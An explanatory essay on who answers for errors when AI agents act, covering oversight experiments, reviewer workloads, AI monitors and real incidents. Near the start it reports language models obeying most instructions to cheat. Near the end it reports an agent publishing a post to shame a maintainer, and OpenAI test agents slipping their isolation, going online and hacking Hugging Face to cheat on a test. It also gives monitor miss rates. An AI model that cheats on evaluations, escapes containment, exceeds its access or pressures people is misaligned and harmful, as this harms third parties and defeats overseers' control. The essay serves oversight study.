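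It also isn't clear that delegating to a machine encourages more cheating than delegating to a human subordinate. In a later experiment, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both a human and a machine. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and there was no evidence that people asked machines to cheat more. In a tax game, where the tax went to the Red Cross, people wanted a machine to declare 82.9% of their income and a human 85.0%.

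The human agents obeyed only about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully, even though refusing cost them money, while the language models obeyed about 60% in the tax game and 95% in the die-roll game. The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, all now old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current agents. A clear ban on misreporting die rolls, added at the end of the user's instructions, reduced cheating the most. But an employee who refuses a dishonest order protects outsiders even when nobody has thought to ban the dishonest act in advance.

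Delegating to a machine can also make people behave better. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (2022) reports this result from a game in which everybody risks a loss unless the group contributes enough. The effect of delegation probably depends on what the interface lets people avoid deciding. Köbis and colleagues recommend avoiding interfaces that make it easy for people to claim they didn't know how the machine would interpret an instruction, and always letting people do the task themselves. In the later experiments, 74% of participants said afterwards that they would prefer to do the task themselves.

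This is a reason for companies to hold the person who sets an agent's goals accountable, as well as the person who checks its work. A finance director who tells the agent to "reduce late payments by Friday" has not told it to skip the bank-detail check. If she had to list the checks it could skip, it would be harder for her to overlook what she was asking for, and the auditor could question her about the list.

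### Two drivers who both make a mistake

People who read about an accident don't necessarily assign blame according to who could have prevented it. In *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018, final version 2020), Awad, Levine and colleagues asked participants about cars that had killed a pedestrian. In most scenarios, a main driver steered and a second driver could intervene, and either driver could be a human or a machine. The two main experiments had 786 and 382 participants.

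If only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver, whether human or machine. If the main driver was heading for the pedestrian and the second driver failed to step in, participants blamed the human more than the machine, regardless of which had been steering. The difference was 17 points in one experiment and 13 in the other, on a scale up to 100.

The second experiment included a fully autonomous car for comparison. Participants gave the machine and its manufacturer an average blame rating of 75.6 when the car drove alone. The rating fell to 59.5 when a human monitor also failed to react, although the machine had made the same mistake. Participants considered the human and the machine equally competent, so low expectations of the machine don't explain the difference.

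This only partly resembles a moral crumple zone. The researchers attribute the difference mainly to participants blaming the machine less, not blaming the human more. The human in the story also did fail to act, and participants could reasonably expect a monitor to intervene. A third experiment, in which the drivers had to choose between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five, found no difference between human and machine.

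A manufacturer that put a human monitor in the car would attract less blame even if the monitor prevented no accidents. Awad and colleagues worry that juries would therefore be too lenient with makers of semi-autonomous cars, and suggest that national safety rules may work better than lawsuits. Real jurors hear evidence and deliberate together, so blame ratings given after a short story only roughly predict their verdicts. The ratings may better predict what journalists and customers will think.

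### The price of overruling an AI

Radiologists often have to decide whether to trust an AI's findings. In a 2025 experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, more than 1,300 people judged a radiologist who had missed an abnormality. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), participants considered the radiologist more culpable if an AI had found the abnormality. Bernstein warned that this could leave the radiologist worse off than if no AI had been used.

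Mock jurors were less likely to find a radiologist liable for missing an abnormality if the AI had missed it too, according to Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. Telling jurors the AI's error rate also made them less likely to find the radiologist liable. That seems sensible, because ignoring an AI that is usually right is more careless than ignoring one that often raises false alarms.

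Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, tested how people in the United States and Germany judge doctors' treatment decisions. The 2,808 participants in the final analysis included 248 German physicians, because German courts rely heavily on medical experts, whereas American courts use lay juries. Each participant read about one cancer patient who had been harmed by chemotherapy. The doctor had given either a standard or a nonstandard dose, and an AI had recommended either that dose or the other one. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether other reasonably careful practitioners could have made the same decision.

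| Who judged | Dose given | AI recommended this dose | AI recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| American adults | Standard | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| American adults | Nonstandard | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German adults | Standard | 5.24 | 4.94 |
| German adults | Nonstandard | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| German physicians | Standard | 6.03 | 5.79 |
| German physicians | Nonstandard | 6.07 | 5.31 |

(The paper prints the physicians' 6.07 as 60.07.) Tacconelli and colleagues mainly compare doctors who accepted advice with doctors who rejected the same advice. They conclude that accepting standard advice looks more reasonable than rejecting it, while accepting and rejecting nonstandard advice look about equally reasonable. But a doctor who rejects the advice also gives a different dose. Each row of the table compares doctors who gave the same dose, and in every row the doctor was rated higher when the AI had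 recommended that dose, though the difference is not statistically significant for German adults judging the nonstandard dose or German physicians judging the standard one. Among Americans, the AI's support raised the rating by 0.42 points for either dose, more than the 0.29 points gained by giving the standard dose.

A gap of 0.42 on a seven-point scale is modest, and every average was on the favourable side, but it could still affect how a careful professional behaves. Suppose a radiologist disagrees with an AI, and mistakenly following it would harm the patient as much as mistakenly overruling it. For the patient's sake, she should overrule the AI whenever she thinks it is probably wrong. But if a mistaken override would bring her twice as much blame as a mistaken agreement, she minimises her expected blame by overruling the AI only when she is more than two-thirds sure it is wrong. When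 she is between 50% and 67% sure, she would therefore protect herself by signing a finding she thinks is probably wrong.

A radiologist can also protect herself from liability in ways that may help the patient. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 participants judged a radiologist who missed an abnormality on a scan. The radiologist made the same error in both versions of the case. Nearly 75% of participants found that the radiologist had failed in the duty of care when she read the scan only once, with the AI's result, compared with 53% when she read it both before and after seeing that result.

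Bernstein told AJMC (2026), a managed-care journal, that an AI's mistake can lead radiologists into errors they would not make alone, so reading the scan first is probably good practice. But the experiment tested only how jurors viewed the extra reading, and a hospital could get the same sympathy from them with a first reading that lasted ten seconds. According to AJMC, it is also unknown whether two readings would reduce liability if the AI missed the abnormality too.

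### What Maria would need

The laboratory evidence for accountability comes mainly from people who had a good way to check the machine. In Skitka's baseline experiment, the aid shared a screen with instruments that never failed, and a gauge stayed in its danger zone for ten seconds if nobody reacted. In a similar simulator, having to justify their accuracy gave students a reason to check the instruments. If Maria's screen shows only the supplier that the agent has chosen, she can feel fully accountable but has nothing to compare it with. Accountability would be much more likely to improve her work if she had the bank details from the invoice and a minute to check each large payment. Without these, naming her as the accountable person would mostly affect whom people blame for a loss.

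Even with the right information, eight simulator flights lasting 67 minutes in total are a poor substitute for a job. Wilkins notes that nobody knows how long the effect of accountability lasts, and that an authority figure was usually in the room in earlier experiments. Maria would have to stay alert for months, with the finance director upstairs rather than in the room.

Supervising an agent also takes more than judging separate answers. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the overseer has to follow the agent's plan, understand its earlier steps and predict what each new one will do. They also cite evidence that people lose the skills they need for this as they use automation more. The paper argues from existing research, so it doesn't show how much accountability could offset that loss.

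The furniture maker could test part of this if it had enough clerks. It would tell a randomly chosen half that they would have to explain any wrong payment they approved, and give both halves the same time and information. If accountability raised the share of errors they caught from 20% to 40%, the company would need about 80 wrong payments in each group for a good chance of detecting the improvement. If one payment in 1,000 were wrong and each clerk checked 200 payments a day, a group of ten clerks would take 40 working days to check 80 wrong payments.

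Planting an error in every 50 payments would cut this to two days. But a clerk who finds four mistakes a day has a better reason to keep looking than one who might find a single mistake a week.

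## What happens to human review when agents act faster than people

Giving Maria a minute for each large payment helps only while she can keep up with the agent. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) that human slowness could mean "our effective control of our machines may be nullified", just as a driver who reacts too late hits the wall even if the brakes are good.

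Human supervisors need to know when to intervene, as well as react quickly enough. Wiener pointed out that people with locomotor ataxia, a nerve disorder, can have healthy muscles and still be unable to stand because they can't sense their body's position. A supervisor who has a stop button but doesn't know when to press it has a similar problem. Wiener also described a bottle factory that runs at maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt because he learns six months too late that he should have stopped production. The machines didn't have to be especially fast to ruin him, because he was so slow to find out that the bottles weren't selling.

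The damage an agent does depends on how fast it works and how long people take to notice that something is wrong. Suppose an agent pays a £500 bill every ten seconds and starts sending the money to the wrong accounts. If a reviewer notices after 20 minutes, the agent has made 120 bad payments, worth £60,000. Noticing after ten minutes would halve the loss, but if the agent also worked twice as fast, the loss would still be £60,000.

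Wiener wanted people's understanding of a machine to develop as fast as its performance. He had already seen a small example of understanding falling behind, when programs that learned checkers could beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of training. But his essay contains no measurements of people supervising machines, and plenty of fast machines are safe. Whether reviewers can keep up with agents depends on how much the agents do and how long a proper check takes.

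### One reviewer and 20 agents

Suppose the furniture maker now has 20 agents, which pay invoices, change orders and write to suppliers. Each agent submits 30 items a day for Maria's approval, or 600 in total. She needs three minutes to check an item properly, so even without breaks she can check only 160 in an eight-hour day.

If the reviewer spends three minutes on each item, the queue grows by 440 items a day. After a five-day week, 2,200 items are waiting, which is nearly 14 days' work. To clear the queue every evening, she would have to review each item in 48 seconds.

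The company could hire three more reviewers, and four reviewers for 20 agents might be a good bargain if the agents do the work of 40 clerks. But the company would have to double the number of reviewers each time the number or speed of the agents doubled, and it bought the agents to avoid that kind of hiring.

It could also have the agents escalate only a quarter of the items. Maria would then review 150 a day, which would take her seven and a half hours at three minutes each. How well this works depends on which quarter she sees. Suppose 2% of the items are wrong, which is 12 a day. Suppose also that Maria catches 80% of the errors she sees when she spends three minutes on each item, but only 10% when she spends 48 seconds.

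| What Maria reviews | Time for each item | Errors she sees | Errors she catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 600 items | 48 seconds | 12 | 1.2 |
| A random 150 | About 3 minutes | 3 | 2.4 |
| The riskiest 150, if they contain nine of the errors | About 3 minutes | 9 | 7.2 |

With these catch rates, reviewing everything is the worst of the three options. In simulations, too, safety can peak at an escalation rate well below 100%.

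A random sample is a poor way to prevent harm, because nine of the 12 errors never reach Maria. It is much better for measuring how often the agents make errors. If she found three errors in one day's sample, the true error rate could plausibly be from 0.7% to 5.7%. If she found 60 in a month's samples, the range would narrow to between 1.6% and 2.6%, though she would have to allow for errors she overlooked. These estimates help prevent harm only if somebody uses them to improve the agents or restrict what they do.

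The third option catches the most errors, but only if the rule for picking risky items is good. Whoever writes that rule affects the day's losses more than Maria does. She can't tell that the rule is bad from the items it selects, so the company should also give her some it didn't select. If she reviewed 130 risky items and 20 random ones, she would catch slightly fewer errors but get some idea of what the rule misses.

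Even 150 items may be too many if the agents need quick answers. Work arrives unevenly, and a reviewer who is busy 94% of the time has little slack to catch up. If items arrived at random moments and each took exactly three minutes, the average item would wait about 22 minutes in the long run before Maria opened it. A second reviewer would cut the average wait to less than a minute, but both reviewers would be idle for more than half the day. Fire brigades pay for idle time so that they can respond quickly, but an office manager trying to save money on invoices probably won't.

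### What users of coding agents approve

The best records of how people supervise agents come from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Until August 2026, by default it asked the user for permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with Claude Code and with agents that other companies built on Anthropic's models.

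People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with 750 sessions. Some of the more experienced users may have disliked the default from the start and only later changed it.

The median run lasts about 45 seconds, less time than Maria needs to check one item. But the longest one in 1,000 runs grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, before shortening somewhat.

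Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.) Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users have switched from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than it looks, because someone who has turned off approvals probably gets more actions in each turn. If experienced users' turns contained twice as many actions, they would be interrupting slightly less per action than new users.

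People also interrupt for reasons that have little to do with safety. The most common reason was to supply technical context or a correction (32%), and the next was that Claude was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Others already had enough help, wanted to do the next step themselves or had changed their minds about the task. Some of the corrections may have prevented damage, but the study doesn't show how many.

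In the agents that other companies had built, a person was involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on the most complex ones. Both figures are probably too high, because the Claude model that classified the actions sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none.

People approve nearly all of Claude Code's permission requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the approval rate at 93%, and by August 2026 the company was reporting 97%. An attentive user would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were harmless, so neither figure shows that people are careless.

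Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment that comes much closer to measuring attention. A research vendor paid 1,053 professional testers to work on a coding project. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission request with an obviously dangerous command. The testers knew someone was evaluating them but not what the evaluation was about. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the command.

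Reviewers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The testers had little to lose, since the code wasn't theirs or their employer's. A programmer whose company's customer database was at stake might read more carefully. Low stakes can't easily explain the decline, though, because they were just as low at the start of the session. But the testers who got through 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest, in which case tiredness would explain only part of the decline.

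These figures all come from Anthropic, which benefits when customers let its agents run for longer, and they mostly concern programming. Anthropic can see every click, so its data are better than an outsider's would be, but it also chooses what to publish.

### More code than people can review

In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, outside researchers He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied the records of a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling productivity with AI within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague normally reviews before it becomes part of the product.

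By April 2026 each engineer was producing almost twice as many items for review. The company's total had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but only 1.5 times as many people were reviewing, so each reviewer's load doubled.

The share of changes that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. Because the total number of changes had tripled, the number that no human reviewed rose roughly ninefold. The share with a written comment from a reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. The median reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, but approved about twice as many without comment. The share of changes that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.

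So far, the company doesn't seem to have suffered for it. The share of changes that engineers later reversed fell slightly, and changes written by AI weren't followed by an unusual number of bug fixes. Perhaps much of the old reviewing was unnecessary. But the data don't include outages or undiscovered defects, and code that is hard to maintain may take years to cause trouble. He and colleagues conclude that quality didn't drop suddenly, but they can't rule out a slower decline.

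People still thought about the changes they reviewed. Compared with other changes by the same author in the same month, those with an AI label drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to get from first review to approval. The company kept up mainly by letting work bypass its human reviewers. It had unlimited budgets for AI tools and a public target to meet, so other companies may have changed less.

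Amplifying's *Coding Agents*, a small survey, looked at 230 pull requests made by agents and accepted by established projects in May and June 2026, and found that 44.3% had no human reviewer. Some of these changes probably had a human reader, since the person running the agent may have read the code without leaving a formal review. For OpenAI's Codex, the median time from proposal to acceptance was 11 minutes. GitHub, the website that hosts much of this work, says that more than one in five reviews there now involve an agent, according to Osmani's *Agentic Code Review*.

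Software may be one of the safer places to reduce human review. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, calls it an exception because a computer can test a program and mistakes tend to show up quickly. Checking an agent's legal work takes a qualified lawyer, so a law firm that copied a software company and removed its reviewers would have no such tests to catch mistakes.

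### Approval fatigue and lost practice

Approval fatigue is the decline in a person's attention as they approve request after request. It differs from automation bias because people can stop reading requests without having any opinion about whether the machine is right.

Approving requests without reading them is fairly rational. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous and each takes 20 seconds to read, a user must read for about five and a half hours, on average, to find one dangerous command. Most users have other work to do, and they become more confident in skipping requests each time nothing goes wrong.

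Users of Claude Code reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of its requests to run a command. A plan concerns what the user wants, which the user knows better than Claude does, whereas judging a command may require knowing how an obscure option affects a server. This suggests that agents should ask people fewer questions and limit them to things people understand.

Users can instead stop agents from asking for permission. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without approval, and many of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission requests switched off. A company that counted approvals to measure how well its staff supervised their agents would miss all of these sessions.

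Reviewers lose their skill more slowly than their attention. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation": the more an automated system does, the less practice its operators get, yet they still have to take over in the most difficult cases. Mitchell and colleagues see the same irony in the supervision of AI agents. They cite evidence that experienced developers treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests.

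Maria paid invoices herself for years, so she knows that Harlow Timber sends large bills and Harlow Trimming small ones. Her successor will have learned the job by approving what the agent did. The company could have the successor spend one day in ten processing invoices by hand. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this kind of practice in general terms, but it would help only when the agent failed.

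The paper also proposes breaks, rotating people between tasks, and having the agent finish a sensible unit of work before it asks for review. It suggests that reviewers record their own opinion before seeing the agent's. A company can watch for a reviewer who gets faster while approving the same share of requests, though it could easily use those data to rank staff. The paper doesn't test these proposals on people supervising agents.

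Tired reviewers may make later agents worse. If a developer treats each approval as a sign of good work and trains the next model on those approvals, the model learns to produce whatever people approve most readily, which could be correct work or a short, confident summary. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a risk and don't claim to have observed it.

### Limits, irreversible actions and delays

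A company can reduce the number of decisions people have to review by setting limits on its agents in advance. A payment agent that needs approval to spend more than £20,000 an hour can't lose £60,000 in 20 minutes before anyone notices. An agent with access to only one folder can't delete the rest of the company's files.

The security newsletter Resilient Cyber reports that Simon Willison prefers this kind of barrier, built into the operating system, to protections that rely on AI. A firewall rule treats the same action the same way every time, whereas an AI system may allow it one day and block it the next. A predictable rule also helps with accountability, because an auditor can read it and ask who set it.

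Limits are a poor way to separate legitimate actions from mistaken ones. A cap of £10,000 a payment would let an agent send five £8,000 payments to the wrong Harlow. A daily cap for each supplier would catch that, but would also hold up a genuine delivery of oak in a busy week. Each new task needs new settings, and Anthropic describes the isolated environments that confine its agent as safe but "high-maintenance". People also loosen limits that get in their way, as Claude Code users do when they write broad rules for themselves.

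Another option is to require approval only for actions that nobody can undo. In Anthropic's February study, only 0.8% of actions, such as sending an email to a customer, appeared irreversible. At that rate, Maria would review about five of the 600 items a day and could spend the whole morning on them.

But the share of tasks that include an irreversible action can be much higher than 0.8%. If tasks take 50 actions each, and every action has an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, about a third of tasks will include at least one. The 0.8% figure also comes from a sample in which nearly half the actions were software engineering, where old versions of a file are easy to restore. By contrast, an agent that pays suppliers does something hard to reverse in every job it completes.

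Someone also has to decide which actions count as irreversible. A deleted file can be recovered only if there is a backup and someone notices the file is missing before the backup expires. By asking Maria only about irreversible actions, the company accepts that she will never see most of the small errors, which together might do more harm than the large ones.

Delays make more actions reversible. If the bank held every payment to a changed or unfamiliar account until the following morning, the furniture maker would have overnight to cancel it. The delay helps only if someone checks the payment in that time. The system could email the supplier, Harlow Timber, to say that £40,000 was on its way to an account ending in 4471. Harlow Timber's owner would be a better reviewer than Maria because he knows his own account number.

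Making agents wait for human review gives up some of the speed the company paid for, which matters little for an invoice due in 30 days but a lot for a booking that opens at midnight. Delayed review also becomes less useful as agents build on one another's work. If one agent enters a wrong delivery date and the others spend the night rescheduling drivers around it, correcting the date in the morning won't restore the drivers' original schedules.

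In Claude Code's auto mode, which replaces most permission requests with automated checks, Anthropic lets the agent edit files inside the user's project without any check, because the user can review and undo the edits later. This seems sensible as long as the user reviews the edits before the code is used.

### Letting one AI system watch another

In auto mode, a second AI system checks the agent's actions. It reads what the user asked for and what the agent is about to do, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't argue it into approving an action. A fast first stage blocks anything suspicious, including 8.5% of harmless actions. A slower second stage rechecks everything the first stage blocked, which cuts the share of harmless actions blocked to 0.4%.

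Using a monitor is obviously more convenient, and it may also be much safer. In the experiment with 1,053 testers, the monitor blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers stopped six that the monitor had allowed, and another 110 got past both.

The monitor did less well on real cases. Anthropic collected 52 actions in which an agent had gone beyond what an employee wanted, and the monitor let 17% of them through. With so few cases, the true figure could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For instance, someone who asks an agent to clean up a proposed change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history, as a colleague would probably have understood.

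Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the controlled experiment because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and because an AI model graded the harm.

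Cursor, another coding tool, has a similar monitor. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that it blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and that users are interrupted in only about 7% of conversations. During testing, they looked for actions that the monitor might allow six times out of ten and block the other four, which they took as a sign that its instructions were unclear. Rewriting the instructions makes the monitor more consistent, but a company may still struggle to explain why the monitor blocked a payment one day and allowed the same one the next.

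A monitor doesn't get tired, and in Anthropic's experiment its performance didn't change with the length of the session. But copies of the same monitor will tend to miss the same problem simultaneously at every company that uses it, whereas programmers' oversights vary from person to person. If the monitor and the agent run on the same model, they may also fail to recognize the same mistakes.

It is also less clear who should answer for a monitor's mistakes than for a clerk's. The finance director can ask Maria why she approved a bad payment, but if a monitor approved it, the developer can say that no monitor is perfect and that it published the error rate. The deployer can say that it used the developer's default. In August, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on several of its plans, though it still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.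 A user who didn't notice the new default may not realize that this review is left to her.

The developer should probably answer for how well the monitor works, because only the developer can test it at scale or change it. The deployer should answer for where it relies on the monitor. It knows whether a missed action could lose an afternoon of work or a customer database, and it can set a hard limit that prevents the second kind of loss even if the monitor fails. It can also plant a few forbidden actions each month and see whether the monitor stops them. One named person at the deployer should receive the results and have the power to switch the agents off.

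This kind of testing will matter more if detailed human supervision is often impossible, as METR's Chris Painter told senators. *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026) stressed that policymakers need reliable information about what AI systems have done. Krishnan reports that Painter also asked companies and the government to publish more about how well safeguards work. A furniture maker comparing two monitors now has to rely largely on the companies selling them.

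### Answering for the design

Even if nobody can check each action, people can still answer for how the work was set up. Somebody decided to run 20 agents with one reviewer, and somebody chose the £10,000 limit, the monitor, and the rule that selects the riskiest quarter of items. Unlike Maria, who had 48 seconds, these people had days or weeks to think.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, expects human control to become more remote. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (2026), he said that people now resemble managers of AI employees but may come to resemble the board of directors of a company made up entirely of AIs. They would then depend on explanations written by AI to know what was happening.

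Company directors already answer for thousands of decisions they never see. They can do this only because they have sources of information that managers don't control, such as outside auditors, bank statements and customer complaints. A board that read only the chief executive's reports would be easy to mislead, and so would a finance director who read only the agents' summaries. She also needs the bank's own records and some items that a person has checked from scratch.

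She could sign a one-page statement every quarter giving the number of agents, the number of items each reviewer handles, the share of planted errors that the reviewers and the monitor caught, and the most money the agents could lose before something stopped them. An auditor could test every figure. If the statement showed 600 items a day and one reviewer, the auditor would know before anything went wrong that Maria's approvals meant very little.

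In its February study, Anthropic similarly advises regulators not to require human approval of every action, and to ask instead whether people are in a position to monitor agents and intervene effectively. This advice suits a company that sells agents, but it also fits the evidence on approvals. "In a position to intervene" is a vague standard, though, and a company could claim to meet it by pointing to a stop button. A regulator would do better to ask how many planted errors the company's staff caught in the past month, and how long they took to stop an agent in a drill.

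Holding people accountable for the design has a drawback for anyone affected by an error. If the company knowingly accepts 12 errors a day, catches seven and corrects the agents' rules every quarter, its design may be reasonable. But Harlow Timber's owner will not be satisfied to hear that his £40,000 fell within the expected error rate. He still needs a person who can look at his payment and correct it, and the company has to pay for that person's time on top of the reviewing. A designer can also use averages to avoid blame, because almost any single loss looks acceptable next to 600 items a day.

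It works best where one organisation controls all the agents. Reid and colleagues distinguish this from cases where several organisations share a platform under agreed rules, and cases where agents meet on the open internet with nobody in charge. The finance director can answer for how her 20 agents work together. If one of them negotiates with a timber merchant's agent, she can still set her own agent's spending limit, but she can't see how the merchant's agent works or slow it down.

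The finance director can slow the agents down inside her own company whenever she likes. If she ran 12 agents instead of 20, they would raise 360 items a day instead of 600, and Maria would have 80 seconds for each. If Maria reviewed only the riskiest 150 and the rest went to the monitor, she could still spend three minutes on each. If the finance director knows this and keeps all 20 agents running with Maria reviewing everything, the auditor should take the day's errors up with the finance director.

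## Incidents and who answered for them

After real accidents, people do not always look as far up the organisation as an auditor who raises Maria's errors with the finance director. In five well-known cases since 2012, the consequences have fallen on a company, on a driver and, at least once, on nobody.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On the morning of 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, received 212 small orders from its customers. Because of a fault, its trading software didn't register when it had filled an order, so it kept buying and selling for about 45 minutes. Knight was left with billions of dollars' worth of unwanted shares and lost more than $460 million.

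People at Knight had more than 45 minutes to prevent this. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), which settled its case against the company, a Knight system sent staff 97 automatic emails about the fault between about 8:01 and the market's opening at 9:30. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. After the opening, senior staff saw a huge position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but their screen didn't show limits and nothing stopped the orders automatically. Technicians then made things worse by removing the new software from the seven servers where it was working properly.

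The trouble began when a technician didn't copy the new software to the eighth server. Knight had no rule requiring a second person to check. The SEC brought its case against the company alone and didn't name the technician. Knight paid a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings. It also had to hire an independent consultant to review its controls, and couldn't dismiss the consultant without the SEC's permission. Investors had already saved the company from bankruptcy, and it later merged with a competitor, Getco, according to Finextra's *Knight Capital reaches $12m SEC settlement over IT meltdown*.

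The penalty was less than 3% of what Knight had already lost, so it can't have added much to the company's reasons for being careful. The consultant was probably more useful. Ten months before the disaster, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its trading desks used test data by mistake, and it fixed that problem without asking whether its other systems could also send bad orders.

The Knight case is evidence against relying on a chief executive's signature to guarantee good controls, as the American rule on brokers' risk limits does. Knight's chief executive had signed the required certificate in March 2012 without noticing that it stated only that Knight had "processes" for complying with the rule, not that its controls complied. Eight senior employees had signed supporting statements, and they all believed that Knight was in compliance. More signatures wouldn't have helped,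 because the company's review had never covered what would happen if this software failed.

### The test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was 49, as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat, and her job was to watch the road and take over if necessary.

The car detected Herzberg about six seconds before it hit her, but its built-in emergency braking was disabled, as KQED reported from the preliminary findings. The system could not classify her as a pedestrian, a vehicle or a bicycle. According to WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian*, it recognised that she was moving into the car's path only 1.2 seconds before the crash, too late to brake safely.

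Vasquez looked back at the road about one second before the impact. At 39 miles per hour, the car travelled about 17 metres in that second. An attentive driver would have had more time to react, though how much more depends on when Herzberg became visible in the dark. The police found that Vasquez had been watching an episode of the TV singing contest *The Voice*. The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, gave her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks as a contributing factor.

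The criminal justice system assigned responsibility differently, punishing the driver but not the company. In March 2019 an Arizona county prosecutor announced no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. The following year a grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years' supervised probation. Uber had settled privately with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash.

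People often cite Vasquez as an example of a moral crumple zone, but comparing her with Maria without qualification would be misleading.

The safety driver had one main task, and the time and controls to do it. But Uber had asked her to watch a car that nearly always drove itself, which people are bad at, and had left out a safeguard for when she looked away. Uber's managers could have predicted that some driver would eventually look away, though not which one.

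The NTSB made six recommendations, according to ISHN's *NTSB report on deadly automated vehicle crash slams Uber for safety lack*. One was that federal regulators should require companies to submit a safety assessment before testing self-driving cars on public roads. The NTSB can't enforce its recommendations. Uber sold its self-driving unit well before Vasquez pleaded guilty, so the prosecution can't be the reason Uber stopped testing its cars on public roads.

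### An agent with an anonymous owner

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps maintain Matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. In February 2026 he rejected a change to its code from an account called crabby-rathbun. The account replied with a link to a blog post accusing him of prejudice. Willison (2026) thought the account was running on OpenClaw, the open-source agent, and acting autonomously.

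In The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh described the agent's post as an attempt to damage his reputation and shame him into accepting its code. He could not say who owned the agent. Its operator came forward a few days later, but only anonymously. The Decoder reports that the operator called the project a "social experiment" to find out whether an agent could contribute to open-source software without human help. The operator apologised to Shambaugh and said he had neither ordered the post nor read it before the agent published it.

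The operator could have intervened by requiring the agent to show him anything before publishing it, and his defence amounts to an admission that he did not. Nobody outside can check his account. If he told the agent to write the post, or wrote it himself, this was ordinary harassment that he blamed on the agent.

An anonymous apology provides little accountability. Shambaugh got an explanation, but he couldn't question the person who gave it, and that person faced no public consequences. A court might be able to make the website that hosted the account hand over its information about the owner, but Shambaugh would first have to bring a case. A signed credential linking the agent to its owner would have made the owner much easier to identify, but agents don't need one to open an account or start a blog.

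### Six weeks of warnings at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Some of the tasks in the test were impossible. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart from one another and off the internet, but the agents got around both restrictions and attacked Hugging Face to look for a way to cheat on the test.

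Published counts of the agents range from one to thousands. Hugging Face at first blamed "an autonomous AI agent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) described thousands of agents exchanging messages. The best figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which drew on OpenAI's records. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 used an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of those took part in the attack.

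The activity inside Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days, but OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble long before that. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the company's technical report give these dates:

- **Late May:** an internal team saw an agent using a message board and getting internet access it wasn't supposed to have.
- **27 June:** after an alert, responders traced suspicious activity to the hacking test. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it.
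- **4–7 July:** the agents' activity crashed an internal service. Staff took it offline, made repairs and resumed testing.
- **8 July:** agents were back on the internet.
- **11–13 July:** agents broke into Hugging Face's systems.
- **19–21 July:** a security alert led OpenAI to investigate. It connected its agents to the break-in on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

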